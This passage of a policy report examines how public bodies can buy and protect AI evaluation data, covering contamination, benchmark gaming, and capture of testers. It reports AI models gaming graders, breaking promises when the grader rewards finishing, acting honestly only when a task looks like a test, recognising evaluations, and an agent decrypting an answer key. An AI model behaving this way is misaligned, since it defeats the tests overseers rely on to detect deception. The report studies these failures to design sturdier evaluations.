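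| Subject | What the specification could require |
|---|---|
| Question to raters | "Which answer would you rather receive?", with "neither" and "no preference" as options |
| People | 2,000 adults, in proportion to the population by age, sex and region, plus extra people from small groups so that each named group has at least 200 |
| Answers to compare | From at least four models, with real differences in viewpoint or tone; an expert removes factual errors first |
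| Records | Every individual choice, its time, and the rater's relevant background, without names |
| Pay | A stated hourly rate that covers training and any work the supplier later rejects |
| Consent | Raters learn who is paying, whether companies may train models on their choices, and how long they have to withdraw |
| Results | Separate figures for each group, with margins of error, and the formula for any overall figure |
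| Consistency | Each rater sees 5% of the comparisons again a week later |

With 200 people in a group, the margin of error is at most about seven percentage points. With 20 people, it could be up to 22 points, which is too wide to be much use. The buyer can correct for the extra people from small groups by giving each of them less weight in national figures.

Paying raters by the hour matters for quality as well as fairness. At 50p per comparison, a rater who spends three minutes reading each one carefully earns £10 an hour, while one who clicks every 20 seconds earns £90. Branford and Kraft point out that people who label data often have low and unstable pay, work in isolation and suffer psychological distress. The *TASTE* researchers, by contrast, earned professional rates and knew what the data was for.

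A buyer can check nearly everything in the table, even though preferences have no answer key. It can inspect payment records, compare the sample with the census and see how often raters make the same choice when asked again. These checks cover how the supplier did the work, so preference data suits a direct contract better than a bounty for each preference, which would attract the raters who click fastest.

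### Labels that AI secretly wrote

A supplier can now generate labels with an AI model for almost nothing and sell them as human work. Individual raters can also use a model without telling the supplier. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33 to 46% of the online workers in a small experiment had used a language model to summarise medical abstracts. Models have improved a great deal since, which makes using them more tempting.

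Undisclosed AI labels may not matter much for questions with a checkable answer, since a correct answer is correct whoever wrote it. Zhai and colleagues openly used AI models to help find errors. The labels matter more for expert judgements and preferences, where the buyer is paying to learn what people think. They are especially harmful in a dataset used to check AI graders. For example, a grader might agree with real experts 70% of the time and with labels from a similar AI model 95% of the time. If 40% of the "expert" labels secretly come from that model, the grader will seem to agree with experts 80% of the time, and the buyer will trust it more than it should.

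To catch experts who copy their labels from a model, the buyer can plant items on which the leading models make the same mistake but careful experts rarely do. Software that detects AI writing won't catch them, because a label that consists of "A" or "B" contains no writing to examine. If there are 20 planted items and an honest expert has a 10% chance of getting each one wrong, the chance of that expert getting ten or more wrong is less than one in 100,000, whereas someone who copies a model will get most of them wrong. The buyer has to replace these items as models improve, and some day it may not be able to find any. It should also treat a bad result as a reason to investigate rather than proof of copying, since experts may share some of the models' misconceptions.

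Watching people work is more reliable, but it costs more. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions. A researcher who let an AI model choose a score would find it harder to explain to a colleague, although each pair had only about four minutes per proposal. A buyer could also call a random tenth of the experts and ask them to explain a few of their labels. For the most sensitive data, it could have the experts work in a supervised room.

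The contract should say which uses of AI the buyer allows. Baig and colleagues describe in some detail how they used AI, including to write the proposals, sort the reasons for disagreement and draft text. A public buyer could require a similar statement with each batch, keep the right to inspect work logs, and hold back 10% of the price for six months in case the statement is false. These terms are easy to enforce against a firm that wants more government work, but much harder against an anonymous entrant who has already collected a bounty.

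## Whether the tests can be kept out of training data

A dataset can pass every acceptance test and still be of little use a year later because AI developers have trained models on it. This can happen by accident, since models learn from huge collections of web text that can include test questions. A model may then answer factual questions from memory. A deception task has no answer to memorise, but a model that saw the task's simulated office during training may recognise it and behave well only there.

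### How an item leaks

Tests get into training data most simply by being published. Once a test is on the web, copies spread to forums, code sites and exam-preparation pages, and deleting the original doesn't remove them.

Developers can filter exact copies of test questions out of training data fairly easily, but not rewordings. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, which is public, for items that set the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple programming exercises, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a harder set from programming contests. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these rewordings. MBPP is an extreme case because many tutorials cover the same exercises, whereas few web pages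 describe the kind of scenario used in alignment tests, such as an AI agent misleading its manager in a fictional office.

Spiesberger and colleagues also trained small models on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning test, with the rewordings about as frequent as they are in real training data. Scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points. The effect varied between benchmarks, and scores on related tests mostly did not rise. A buyer that publishes part of a test may therefore weaken the part it keeps secret. This is a reason against letting an academic team publish 50 of 500 deception tasks as examples.

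Running a test also exposes it to the model's developer in most cases, because most leading models run only on their developers' servers, which receive every question. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had to send companies their new arithmetic problems this way for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They believed that companies don't normally train on such data, but kept a few problems back in case some companies did.

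Other people may see the prompts too. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent widely used AI services about two million prompts containing marked web addresses and login details. Outsiders later used some of these addresses and login details, according to a security newsletter, BagheeraAltered's *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (2026). Part of the problem was unauthorised access by companies that run models through online marketplaces, so a tester who deals directly with the developer is probably safer.

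Firms like micro1 supply experts for both AI training and evaluation, so the experts can carry ideas from one job to another. A chemist might write secret test questions one week and training questions for an AI company the next, and the two sets could be similar even if she copied nothing. A company that funds a test may also receive the questions directly, as OpenAI did with much of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems.

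Suppliers also get hacked. The Next Web (2026) reported in April that Meta had paused its work with Mercor, which makes training data for several leading AI companies, after an attack exposed sensitive information about how Mercor's clients train their models. The stolen material included screenshots of contractors' computers, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). Recording experts to check that they aren't copying from a model therefore creates a risk for the buyer, because a recording of someone writing a secret question is another copy of the question that could be stolen.

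Finally, a model with web access can find the answer during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a research agent questions from six medical tests. On MedMCQA, one of the older tests, the agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. After finding the answer to a question, the agent answered correctly more than 95% of the time.

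The effect on the total score is usually smaller, because the agent would have got many of those questions right anyway. Wang and colleagues estimate it at up to 4 points, based on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic found 11 leaks when it ran one configuration of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a web-search test. It blocked the pages and ran those questions again. The model still got eight of them right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

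In 2026, AI agents searched for private scoring material while being tested, so this material has to be kept secret from the tested system too. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) describes one case.

The way a government buys a dataset makes some of these leaks more likely than others.

| | Leaks it makes likelier | What the buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
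| Direct contract | Experts who also write training data; a breach at a supplier that several buyers share | Pay the experts to avoid similar training work for a year |
| Open call | Publication, because academics need papers | State in the call which items must stay secret |
| Prize or bounty | Rejected entries; prompts that entrants try on commercial models | Review designs before anyone writes full items; provide a protected way to test them |
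| Advance purchase commitment | Copies sold to several testers; long storage before the sale | Limit who may buy, and hold back part of the price in case of a leak |

Bounties have an extra problem if they accept only items that current models fail, as Humanity's Last Exam did, because testing an item on a commercial model sends it to the developer's servers. Developers' servers had probably handled every question in that exam before the exam existed. A buyer could instead run the first check with a model on its own computers, though such models tend to be weaker than the best commercial ones.

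With direct contracts, a mistake by one popular supplier can affect many customers. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular, a testing company, blamed a single issue for breaches by models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta during its tests. Those were break-ins by models rather than leaks of test questions, but a leak at a shared supplier could affect just as many customers.

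### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, suffered from contamination and faulty scoring. It has 500 tasks, each based on a real problem in one of 12 public Python projects. The model gets the problem description and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its own fix satisfies hidden checks. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after software engineers screened the tasks. By February 2026, it had decided to stop reporting scores, for reasons given in its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

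OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini gave the line numbers of a change. This is convincing evidence that the material was in the training data, but OpenAI didn't estimate how many points it had added to any model's score.

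Hiding the test file wouldn't have prevented this, because the fixes were already in public code that many developers train on. A buyer that wants a secret test should therefore pay for new material or material from private sources.

The scoring faults would have existed even if no model had ever seen the tasks. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently. They found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole test. Often the hidden checks rejected correct solutions, for instance because they required a function name that wasn't in the task description.

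These faults lower scores. Contamination raises them, in part because a model that remembers the official fix may know the name an unfair check requires and pass it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them referred to a detail from the project's later release notes. The last few points on the test therefore depended partly on memory.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which showed fewer signs of contamination. But it withdrew that advice after its second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the new test's tasks were broken.

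### Comparing old items with new ones

Few buyers can inspect a developer's training data, so they usually have to detect contamination from scores. The basic measure, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sets out, is a model's score on the public items minus its score on unpublished items of matched difficulty. A more careful version subtracts the same gap for a model that can't have seen the old items:

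contamination = (old − new) for the tested model − (old − new) for the clean model

Suppose the public body has 200 old deception tasks that may have leaked and buys 200 new ones of the same kind.

| | Honest on old tasks | Honest on new tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 84% | 72% | 12 points |
| Older model, trained before the old tasks existed | 61% | 58% | 3 points |

The older model's gap suggests that the new tasks are slightly harder, which leaves 9 points that contamination could explain. But the margin of error on those 9 points is about 13 points if the errors are independent, so the difference could be due to chance. Reducing the margin to about 6 points would take 1,000 tasks of each kind. At £9,000 each, the new tasks alone would cost £9 million.

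A cheaper method is to disguise the old items, for example by changing names and wording. Each item is then compared with its original version, which removes much of the noise. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) analysed this method on four tests and found that it could detect effects of 3 to 5 points.

Xiao and Cheng also show why the clean model is necessary. On HellaSwag, one of the four tests, clean models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded items because the rewording had made them harder. Without correcting for that drop, an auditor would have concluded that nearly every model had trained on the test. After the correction, models that had trained on the leaked tests showed an average effect of 19 points, and models that had trained only on the legitimate practice material showed none.

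GSM1k, an arithmetic test by Zhang and colleagues, is the best-known early example of the method. In 2024 they commissioned 1,205 new problems to match GSM8k, a popular public set. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, but the leading models scored about the same on both sets. Matching took a lot of work even for school arithmetic, since the writers had to produce 2,108 problems to get those 1,205.

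In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the disguise method to SWE-bench Verified. They renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. The scores of four models fell by 6 to 14 points. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, dropped from 46.8% to 35.6%. To check that the disguise hadn't made the tasks harder, they also tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release. The model solved 17.27% of them with or without the disguise.

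That check is useful but fairly weak. The model solved only 19 of the newer tasks, so the same percentage drop would have been four or five tasks. Some of the drop may also come from legitimate knowledge, because a programmer who knows a popular project well would be slower if somebody renamed everything in it. But Chen and colleagues also had people question the models about the tasks, and found clear signs of leakage for more than 65% of the tasks.

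Contamination doesn't always change model rankings much. When Xiao and Cheng compared 47 older public models on original and reworded items, none moved more than three places. But in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), accuracy was up to 26 points higher on forecasting questions whose outcomes the models could have seen in training, and removing those questions changed the ranking considerably. Even when the ranking stays the same, contamination can inflate the scores, which is a problem for a government that needs the scores themselves.

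Models do not always score higher on public tests than on unseen ones. *GIM* (2026) compared scores on 615 public and 205 private items and found no model with a systematic advantage on the public ones. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) compared models' scores on Vietnam's 2025 school exams and its unseen 2026 exams, using human candidates' results to adjust for difficulty, and found no clear effect either. In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools, the gaps between public and private tasks ranged from −0.8 to 9.6 points. The paper treats these gaps as a reason to investigate rather than proof of contamination.

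A gap of zero between the public and private scores doesn't prove that a model hasn't trained on the test, though. If training on the public half also raises scores on the private half, as happened with MuSR, the gap doesn't show it. Rewording the items can also miss contamination. Xiao and Cheng's method didn't detect models that had trained on the reworded items, and only entirely new items exposed them.

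### What the defences cost

The cheapest defence is a marker string, a unique run of characters placed in every file of a test. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete the files that contain it. If a model reproduces the string, it was almost certainly trained on one of those files. But the string only helps if developers look for it, and it is lost when somebody rewords an item or copies the item by hand. OpenAI also recommends password protection, which at least stops automatic collection.

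A held-out set costs more because the buyer can't get free help from outsiders and has to run every test itself or supervise whoever does. The buyer may also want a reserve. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, has a public part, a hidden part and a reserve of 672 items, about 40% of the total, to replace the hidden part if it leaks. If a buyer of 500 deception tasks held back the same share, £1.8 million worth of tasks would sit unused while models improved, and some might be too easy by the time the buyer needed them. The reserve also has to stay off developers' servers. *NitiBench+* had already tested 13 models on the full set, so any developer that hosted its own model during the tests had received the reserve too.

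With a rolling pool, the buyer retires some items every year and adds new ones. Replacing 100 of the 500 deception tasks each year would cost £900,000. This works well against slow leaks and provides new items for the comparison described above. But if somebody stole the whole pool at once, 400 of the stolen tasks would still be in use a year later, and replacing them all would take five years. Chen and colleagues add that rolling coding tests are small and cover a limited range of problems, because they depend on whatever has come up recently.

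Under a no-retention agreement, the developer promises to delete the prompts and answers after the test and never to train on them. The agreement costs little, and a public tester should always ask for one, but the tester can't see inside the developer's systems to check that the promise is kept. A tester could plant a few invented facts in the tasks, such as the name of a chemical supplier that doesn't exist, and ask the developer's next model about them. If the model reproduced these facts, that would suggest the developer had trained on the tasks. Failure to reproduce them would prove little, because models don't retain everything they train on. Deleting the prompts and answers also removes records that the developer might need to investigate misuse or a technical fault.

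Secure computing requires less trust. When a model's weights are public, a tester can run the model offline on its own machines. Developers of the leading closed models are unlikely to hand over a copy, since thieves would then have a second place to steal it from. Instead, both sides could use a protected computer that runs the test without showing the questions to the developer or the model to the tester. This requires special hardware and engineers from both sides. If the computer releases only a score, the tester also can't read the conversations to check whether the model treated the simulated office as fiction.

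Most public buyers would probably do best with a held-out test set that has a modest share of its questions replaced regularly, together with marker strings and a no-retention agreement. Secure computing is worth the extra effort for questions about weapons, because a leak could help an attacker as well as spoil the test.

### Secrecy and public money

Outsiders find mistakes that suppliers miss. Reviewers were able to count the errors in Humanity's Last Exam and audit SWE-bench Verified because they could read the questions. Taxpayers also reasonably expect to see what they paid for, and a company whose product fails a secret government test will want to know why.

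Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, makes the case for openness. He set up the American centre that is now CAISI, and wants it to publish some of its evaluations alongside its classified ones, starting with subjects such as biodefence and child safety. To the objection that publication shows adversaries what to evade, he replies that the algorithms protecting federal computer systems are public, and that people trust them for that reason. (He now runs a company that develops AI whose results people can check, so he may gain from a market for verification.)

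The comparison is good, but it supports publishing only part of a test. Cryptographers publish the algorithm and keep the key secret, and nobody can read the messages with the algorithm alone. Test questions are more like the key, since knowing them may let a model pass. The method for writing and scoring them is more like the algorithm. Taylor's argument works better for tasks such as mathematical proofs, where anyone can check the result however the model reached it.

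Esposito and Zhang base their own preference for secret questions and open procedures on how a test's validity, B, changes from one year to the next:

next year's B = (1 − δ) × B + A

A test loses a share of its validity each year, and new work adds some back. The yearly loss is larger if live test items are published, because developers can train on them. Publishing the procedures lets outsiders hold the institute to account, which increases the validity that new work adds.

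In the long run B settles at A/δ. In an invented example, A is 20 and δ is 0.2 for a secret test with open procedures, so B settles at 100. B falls to 50 if publishing the items doubles δ, or if the items stay secret but hidden procedures let the institute get careless and A drops to 10. The formula somewhat overstates the case for secrecy because it leaves out the errors that outsiders would find in published items.

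A secret test can also differ from its public description. Dave and colleagues simulated a market in which AI companies compete on 13 tests. Making the tests private brought scores closer to what users wanted on ten of them and further away on three. For example, the hidden version of a medical test gave more credit for general reasoning than the public version did. The simulation assumed that hidden and public tests weight skills differently, so it doesn't show that real ones do. It still suggests that an independent reviewer should compare the secret items with the published description.

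A public buyer could therefore publish its definition of deception, its scoring rules, its experts' qualifications, the error rate from the acceptance test, and how many tasks it has retired and why. A few outside reviewers, including some nominated by the test's critics, could read the live tasks in a secure room. Zhang and colleagues promised to release all of GSM1k by June 2025, or sooner if the best open models reached 95%. A similar promise would eventually let the public check the buyer's work. Given the MuSR result, though, the buyer should not release any tasks until it has retired the whole design, because models trained on old tasks could do better on new ones of the same kind.

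### Freedom of information

Public bodies also have to answer requests for their records. The main laws have no specific exemption for AI test items, so a buyer has to rely on general ones.

AISI is part of a British ministry, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. Section 24 protects information when national security requires it, section 36 covers harm to the conduct of public affairs, and section 43 covers harm to commercial interests, including the public body's own. Under all three, the ministry has to weigh the public interest in disclosure. It should be able to withhold questions about nerve agents. It can probably withhold deception tasks too, since releasing them would ruin tests the public had paid for, but it would have to make that argument.

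The EU's Regulation 1049/2001 lets the Commission refuse a request for documents if disclosure would undermine public security, commercial interests or the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits. The last two grounds don't apply if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The audit exception suits the AI Office well, because the Office evaluates models to enforce a law and has already asked in its tender for tools that are private to the Commission.

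Test questions are harder to withhold under American law. The Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified material, and its fourth exemption covers confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", which means someone outside the federal government. A supplier's secret questions may qualify, but questions that CAISI's own staff wrote generally won't. Agencies once used the second exemption, for internal personnel rules, to withhold material that could help people evade their checks, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011).

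An American agency that wants to keep an unclassified test secret may therefore be better off licensing the questions from a supplier and promising confidentiality in writing than owning them. The contract then has to bar the supplier from selling the questions to AI companies.

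## Whether scores keep their meaning once developers aim at them

Keeping a test secret stops developers from training on its questions, but they can still train towards whatever it measures. People disagree about whether this is good. Some consider a public benchmark successful when companies train towards it until the leading models all reach the top score, which is the aim of the proposal to tie market access to national tests. Others argue that a safety test is meant to detect danger, and that training towards it can improve a model's score without removing the danger.

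### Steering and alarms

The first view suits the proposed French medical test. Its questions are typical of the work the model would do, so a company that trains for the test ends up with a model that knows more French medicine. The score may exaggerate the improvement, but patients are still better off.

A deception task is different because misleading an imaginary manager harms no one. The buyer has to infer from the model's behavior in the task how it would treat a real manager who isn't checking.

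Suppose developers build 100 models, 10 of which deceive people, and a test catches 8 of the 10. A government that blocks those 8 lets 2 deceptive models through. Now suppose the developers first train all 100 models on tasks much like the test. Of the 10 deceptive models, 5 become honest and the other 5 learn to act honestly only when a task looks like the test. Those 5 all pass, so the government now lets through 5 deceptive models instead of 2, even though developers built half as many.

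The alarm view is compatible with training models for honesty. If developers had made the same five models honest by training on quite different situations, the test would still catch four of the remaining five. The buyer has to keep the test different from the training.

If a regulator uses a test of medical software to detect dangerous products and keep them out of hospitals, a company might train on the conditions the test covers and neglect the rest. The regulator then needs some questions on other conditions, even though it welcomes training for the main test.

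### Raising a score without a leak

A developer that has never seen a test question can still tune its model to the test's format. If every deception task ends with a report to a manager, the developer can train the model to list all failed checks in anything addressed to a manager. The model would pass but might still hide the same failures in a chat with a customer.

Developers can also train on near copies of a test's tasks. Branford and Kraft cite the suspicion that developers do this for the coding test SWE-bench, which would work much like memorising the tasks.

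In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how much this kind of training can help on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers. They trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it from Arena. An AI judge then compared each copy with a Meta model on 500 Arena-style prompts. The copies' win rates rose with the share of Arena data, from 23.5% to 42.7% to 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, an older exam, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data didn't help there.

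Singh and colleagues see this as evidence of overfitting, meaning that the model has learned the peculiarities of one test. That may be too harsh, because MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions about facts, and practice at pleasing chat users is unlikely to teach a model many facts. But the experiment shows that a developer can double its win rate on one test without improving on another.

The third method is to choose which version of a model to submit. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Arena, which puzzled users who found it worse than lower-ranked models. Meta had submitted a version tuned for conversation, slightly different from the public one. Branford and Kraft report that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

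Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Arena before the Llama 4 release. Google had tested 10 between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had tested none. Arena let companies publish only the result they liked best. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on Arena, but they disclosed this, and Arena doesn't deny that private testing took place.

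### The best of 27

Choosing the best result inflates a score even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus some luck, and the highest of many scores usually had good luck. If the luck follows a bell curve with a standard error of s points, the best of n equally good versions scores too high by an average of:

m × s

The value of m depends only on n, the number of versions. It is 0 for one version, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27. With a standard error of 10 points, the best of 27 versions therefore scores about 20 points too high. On Arena's scale, a model with a 20-point lead wins only about 53% of votes, but the leading models are so close together that 20 points can move a model up several places.

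Singh and colleagues tried this by submitting the same model to Arena twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. They also simulated the effect, but the paper reports its size inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

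LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores for the identical models have overlapping margins of error, so the gap is only noise. That is true, but a company exploits such noise when it publishes the best of many scores. LMArena also says that any company may submit as many versions as the site has capacity for.

Arena's better argument, which The Decoder reports, is that it's "a positive thing" if testing helps companies find the version that people prefer. If the true quality of the 27 versions varies with a standard deviation of t points, the winner is better than the average version by m × t²/√(s² + t²), and its score is too high by m × s²/√(s² + t²). When s and t are both 10, the winner is 14 points better than the average version, and its score is 14 points too high. The search therefore does produce a better model, as Arena says, but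 the published score exaggerates how good it is, as Singh and colleagues say. Scoring the winner on a new test would remove the exaggeration, and the company would still have the better model.

The same effect could get a model past a safety threshold. Suppose a government requires honest behaviour on 85% of deception tasks, and a developer has several versions that are each honest 80% of the time. The table shows the chance that at least one passes.

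| Versions tried | Average overstatement on Arena (s = 10) | At least one passes a 100-task test | At least one passes a 500-task test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 13% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 8 points | 34% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 15 points | 75% | 2% |
| 27 | 20 points | 98% | 6% |

A longer test is therefore about as effective as a limit on submissions against versions that score high by luck, but it doesn't protect against a developer that makes versions specifically for the test, as Meta did for Arena.

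### Models that aim at the grader

A model can learn to game its scores even if the developer never intended it to. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The model may learn to do what the developer wants or to do what the grader rewards, and these look the same as long as the grader rewards only what the developer wants.

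Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of AI-written articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership wanted, so they gave the copies no examples of behaviour to imitate.

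Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool in a coding task it could finish only with that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly followed the grader's perceived preferences, regardless of the leadership's. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern, as did an experiment on trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Over four stages of training, the models increasingly favored the grader over users, leadership and a fictional EU law, but their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

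Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. One of these shifted its coding style towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. Another shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 without the training.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce models that aim for whatever the grader rewards, but it comes from one training run of an older model and mostly from short coding tasks. Safety training might reduce the tendency, or it might only teach the model that graders reward honesty. When the late version believed they did, it kept its promise 91% of the time, so it would have scored well on an ordinary honesty test.

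A public buyer that publishes a test's scoring rules lets people see how the government judges deception, but the rules also end up in training data, where models can learn what the grader rewards. The buyer could instead publish its definition of deception at the start and withhold the detailed rules until it retires the test. Outside reviewers could still read the rules in the meantime.

The buyer can't easily repeat the experiment, because it requires retraining the model, and only the developer can retrain a closed model. A government could ask the developer to grant access or to run the experiment under supervision. The documents would be cheap because an AI model writes them, but Højmark and colleagues had to revise theirs many times before the method worked reliably.

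### Models that recognise a test

A model that tries to score well with its grader is most dangerous if it can tell when it is being graded. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which has two co-authors from AISI, showed 12 models a mix of 413 test records and 333 records of real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model tested from each company scored higher than that company's older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and several stronger models have come out since.

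These figures show how well models can spot tests when asked, not how often they consider unprompted whether they are being tested. The figures also depend on the examples of real use. Every model rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by other models, so a careless choice of comparison records can change which model looks best at spotting tests.

Models sometimes mention in their reasoning that they might be in a test. *SayDo* (2026) tests models that control robots. Models with visible reasoning appeared to suspect a test in 19% of dangerous tasks where they answered once, and in 6% of those where they acted, saw the result and acted again. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning contained no sign of suspicion.

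A model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model's awareness of tests was "significant, and not always verbalized". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used the internal activity of six open-weight models to predict, well above chance, whether each was reading a test prompt or a real one.

It's less clear whether recognising a test changes what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) lists conflicting results. When Schoen and colleagues (2025) added or removed thoughts about being tested in models' reasoning, the rate of covert actions changed. Knecht and colleagues (2026) did something similar with open-weight models and found small effects at most.

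In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since an obvious danger could make an episode look like a test and also be easier to avoid. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulation where the correct behaviour might be to refuse, then guessed that the tester wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

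If suspicion did cause the whole difference, the size of the error would depend on how often models suspect a test. If they suspected one 6% of the time, the measured rate of unsafe actions would be about 1 percentage point too low, which a buyer could ignore. But Anthropic reported an 80% rate of spoken suspicion for Claude Sonnet 4.5 late in its training. At that rate, the measurement would be 12 points too low, an error too large to ignore.

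If a model recognises a test, the evaluator may also be unable to reach a conclusion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to know it was being tested. Declining was honest, but a government that had paid £4.5 million for 500 deception tasks would want to learn earlier that models could recognise them.

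The buyer should therefore check how easily models can recognise the tasks as tests before accepting them. Li and colleagues' software needs no access to a model's internals and works with tasks built for Inspect, which AISI already requires. The buyer could mix records from 100 of the tasks with records from 100 real office sessions and ask several leading models to sort them. A fixed pass mark would be risky, because the next model may be better at sorting. The buyer would do better to run this check on the 20 trial tasks first and have the supplier fix any details that reveal them as tests.

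### Terms that make gaming harder

A dataset contract binds the supplier, but it is developers who have a reason to game the test. The contract can forbid the supplier from selling near copies to AI companies as training material. Limits on developers' own conduct have to be set in law or in the agreement under which they let the government test their models.

Singh and colleagues recommend that a company have at most three versions under test at a time, and that every result stay public. The second rule matters more, because a company could test three versions every week and still reach 27 in nine weeks, but all 27 results would be public. A safety tester could be stricter and allow one official attempt, plus another after the developer has fixed a problem. Developers need a way to find problems early, so the tester could give them a practice set with a different design.

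Arena has since adopted rules against what happened with Maverick. Its April 2026 policy requires a company to confirm in writing that the model it submits is the one it will release, and to provide access for at least 30 days. Arena removes the score if the released model differs from the one submitted, or if the company doesn't release the model within two weeks of the score's publication. These terms are sensible, and a government could copy them almost word for word.

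A written promise still needs checking. The tester could open an ordinary customer account and rerun 100 of the tasks without telling the developer. If the model was honest on 95 of those tasks in the official test but only 80 through the customer account, the difference would probably not be due to chance. An ordinary account may not come with a promise to delete the prompts, so the tester should use tasks it was about to retire.

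Unannounced items are the best defence against tuning to a format, provided that they differ from the announced ones in more than wording. If developers know that the tasks take place in offices, the buyer could set 100 of the 500 in a hospital or a family's group chat. In the simulated market of Dave and colleagues, hidden tests had no consistent effect on how well scores matched users' satisfaction when they gave each skill the same weight as the public tests did. The simulation doesn't model memorised questions separately, so it understates what secrecy alone can do, but it supports paying for variety as well as secrecy.

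The buyer also needs a rule for retiring the test. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND. The report recommends tests run by organisations outside the AI companies, with new questions every month or questions generated during the test. If every model gets a top score on the French medical test, the buyer has good reason to move on to harder questions. On the deception test, the same result could mean that all the models are honest or that the test no longer detects deception.

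To help check whether a test still works, the buyer can run it on models that researchers have secretly trained to deceive, which it could also use to decide a supplier's later payment. The buyer might retire the test if it catches fewer than eight in ten of these models, or if leading models mention being tested in more than a tenth of the records. The buyer should set these thresholds in writing before the first result comes in, so that nobody can drop a test because a favoured company failed it. Once the buyer has retired the whole design, it can give the tasks to developers as training material.

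## Whether the evaluated companies can capture the process

A developer that can't game a test may still be able to influence the people who write or run it. With the 500 deception tasks, it could pay the firm that writes them, buy that firm, or hire away its staff. It could own the tasks, or at least get to read them. It could also persuade the public body to test for something less awkward for the developer, such as outright lies instead of half-truths. Finally, it could decide which version of its model the testers see and how long they have with it.

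These routes to capture don't require anyone to falsify a score. Four of the five have a documented case in AI, though there is no public proof in any of those cases that a company changed a result. For the other route, shaping what a public buyer asks for, there are only cases that come close.

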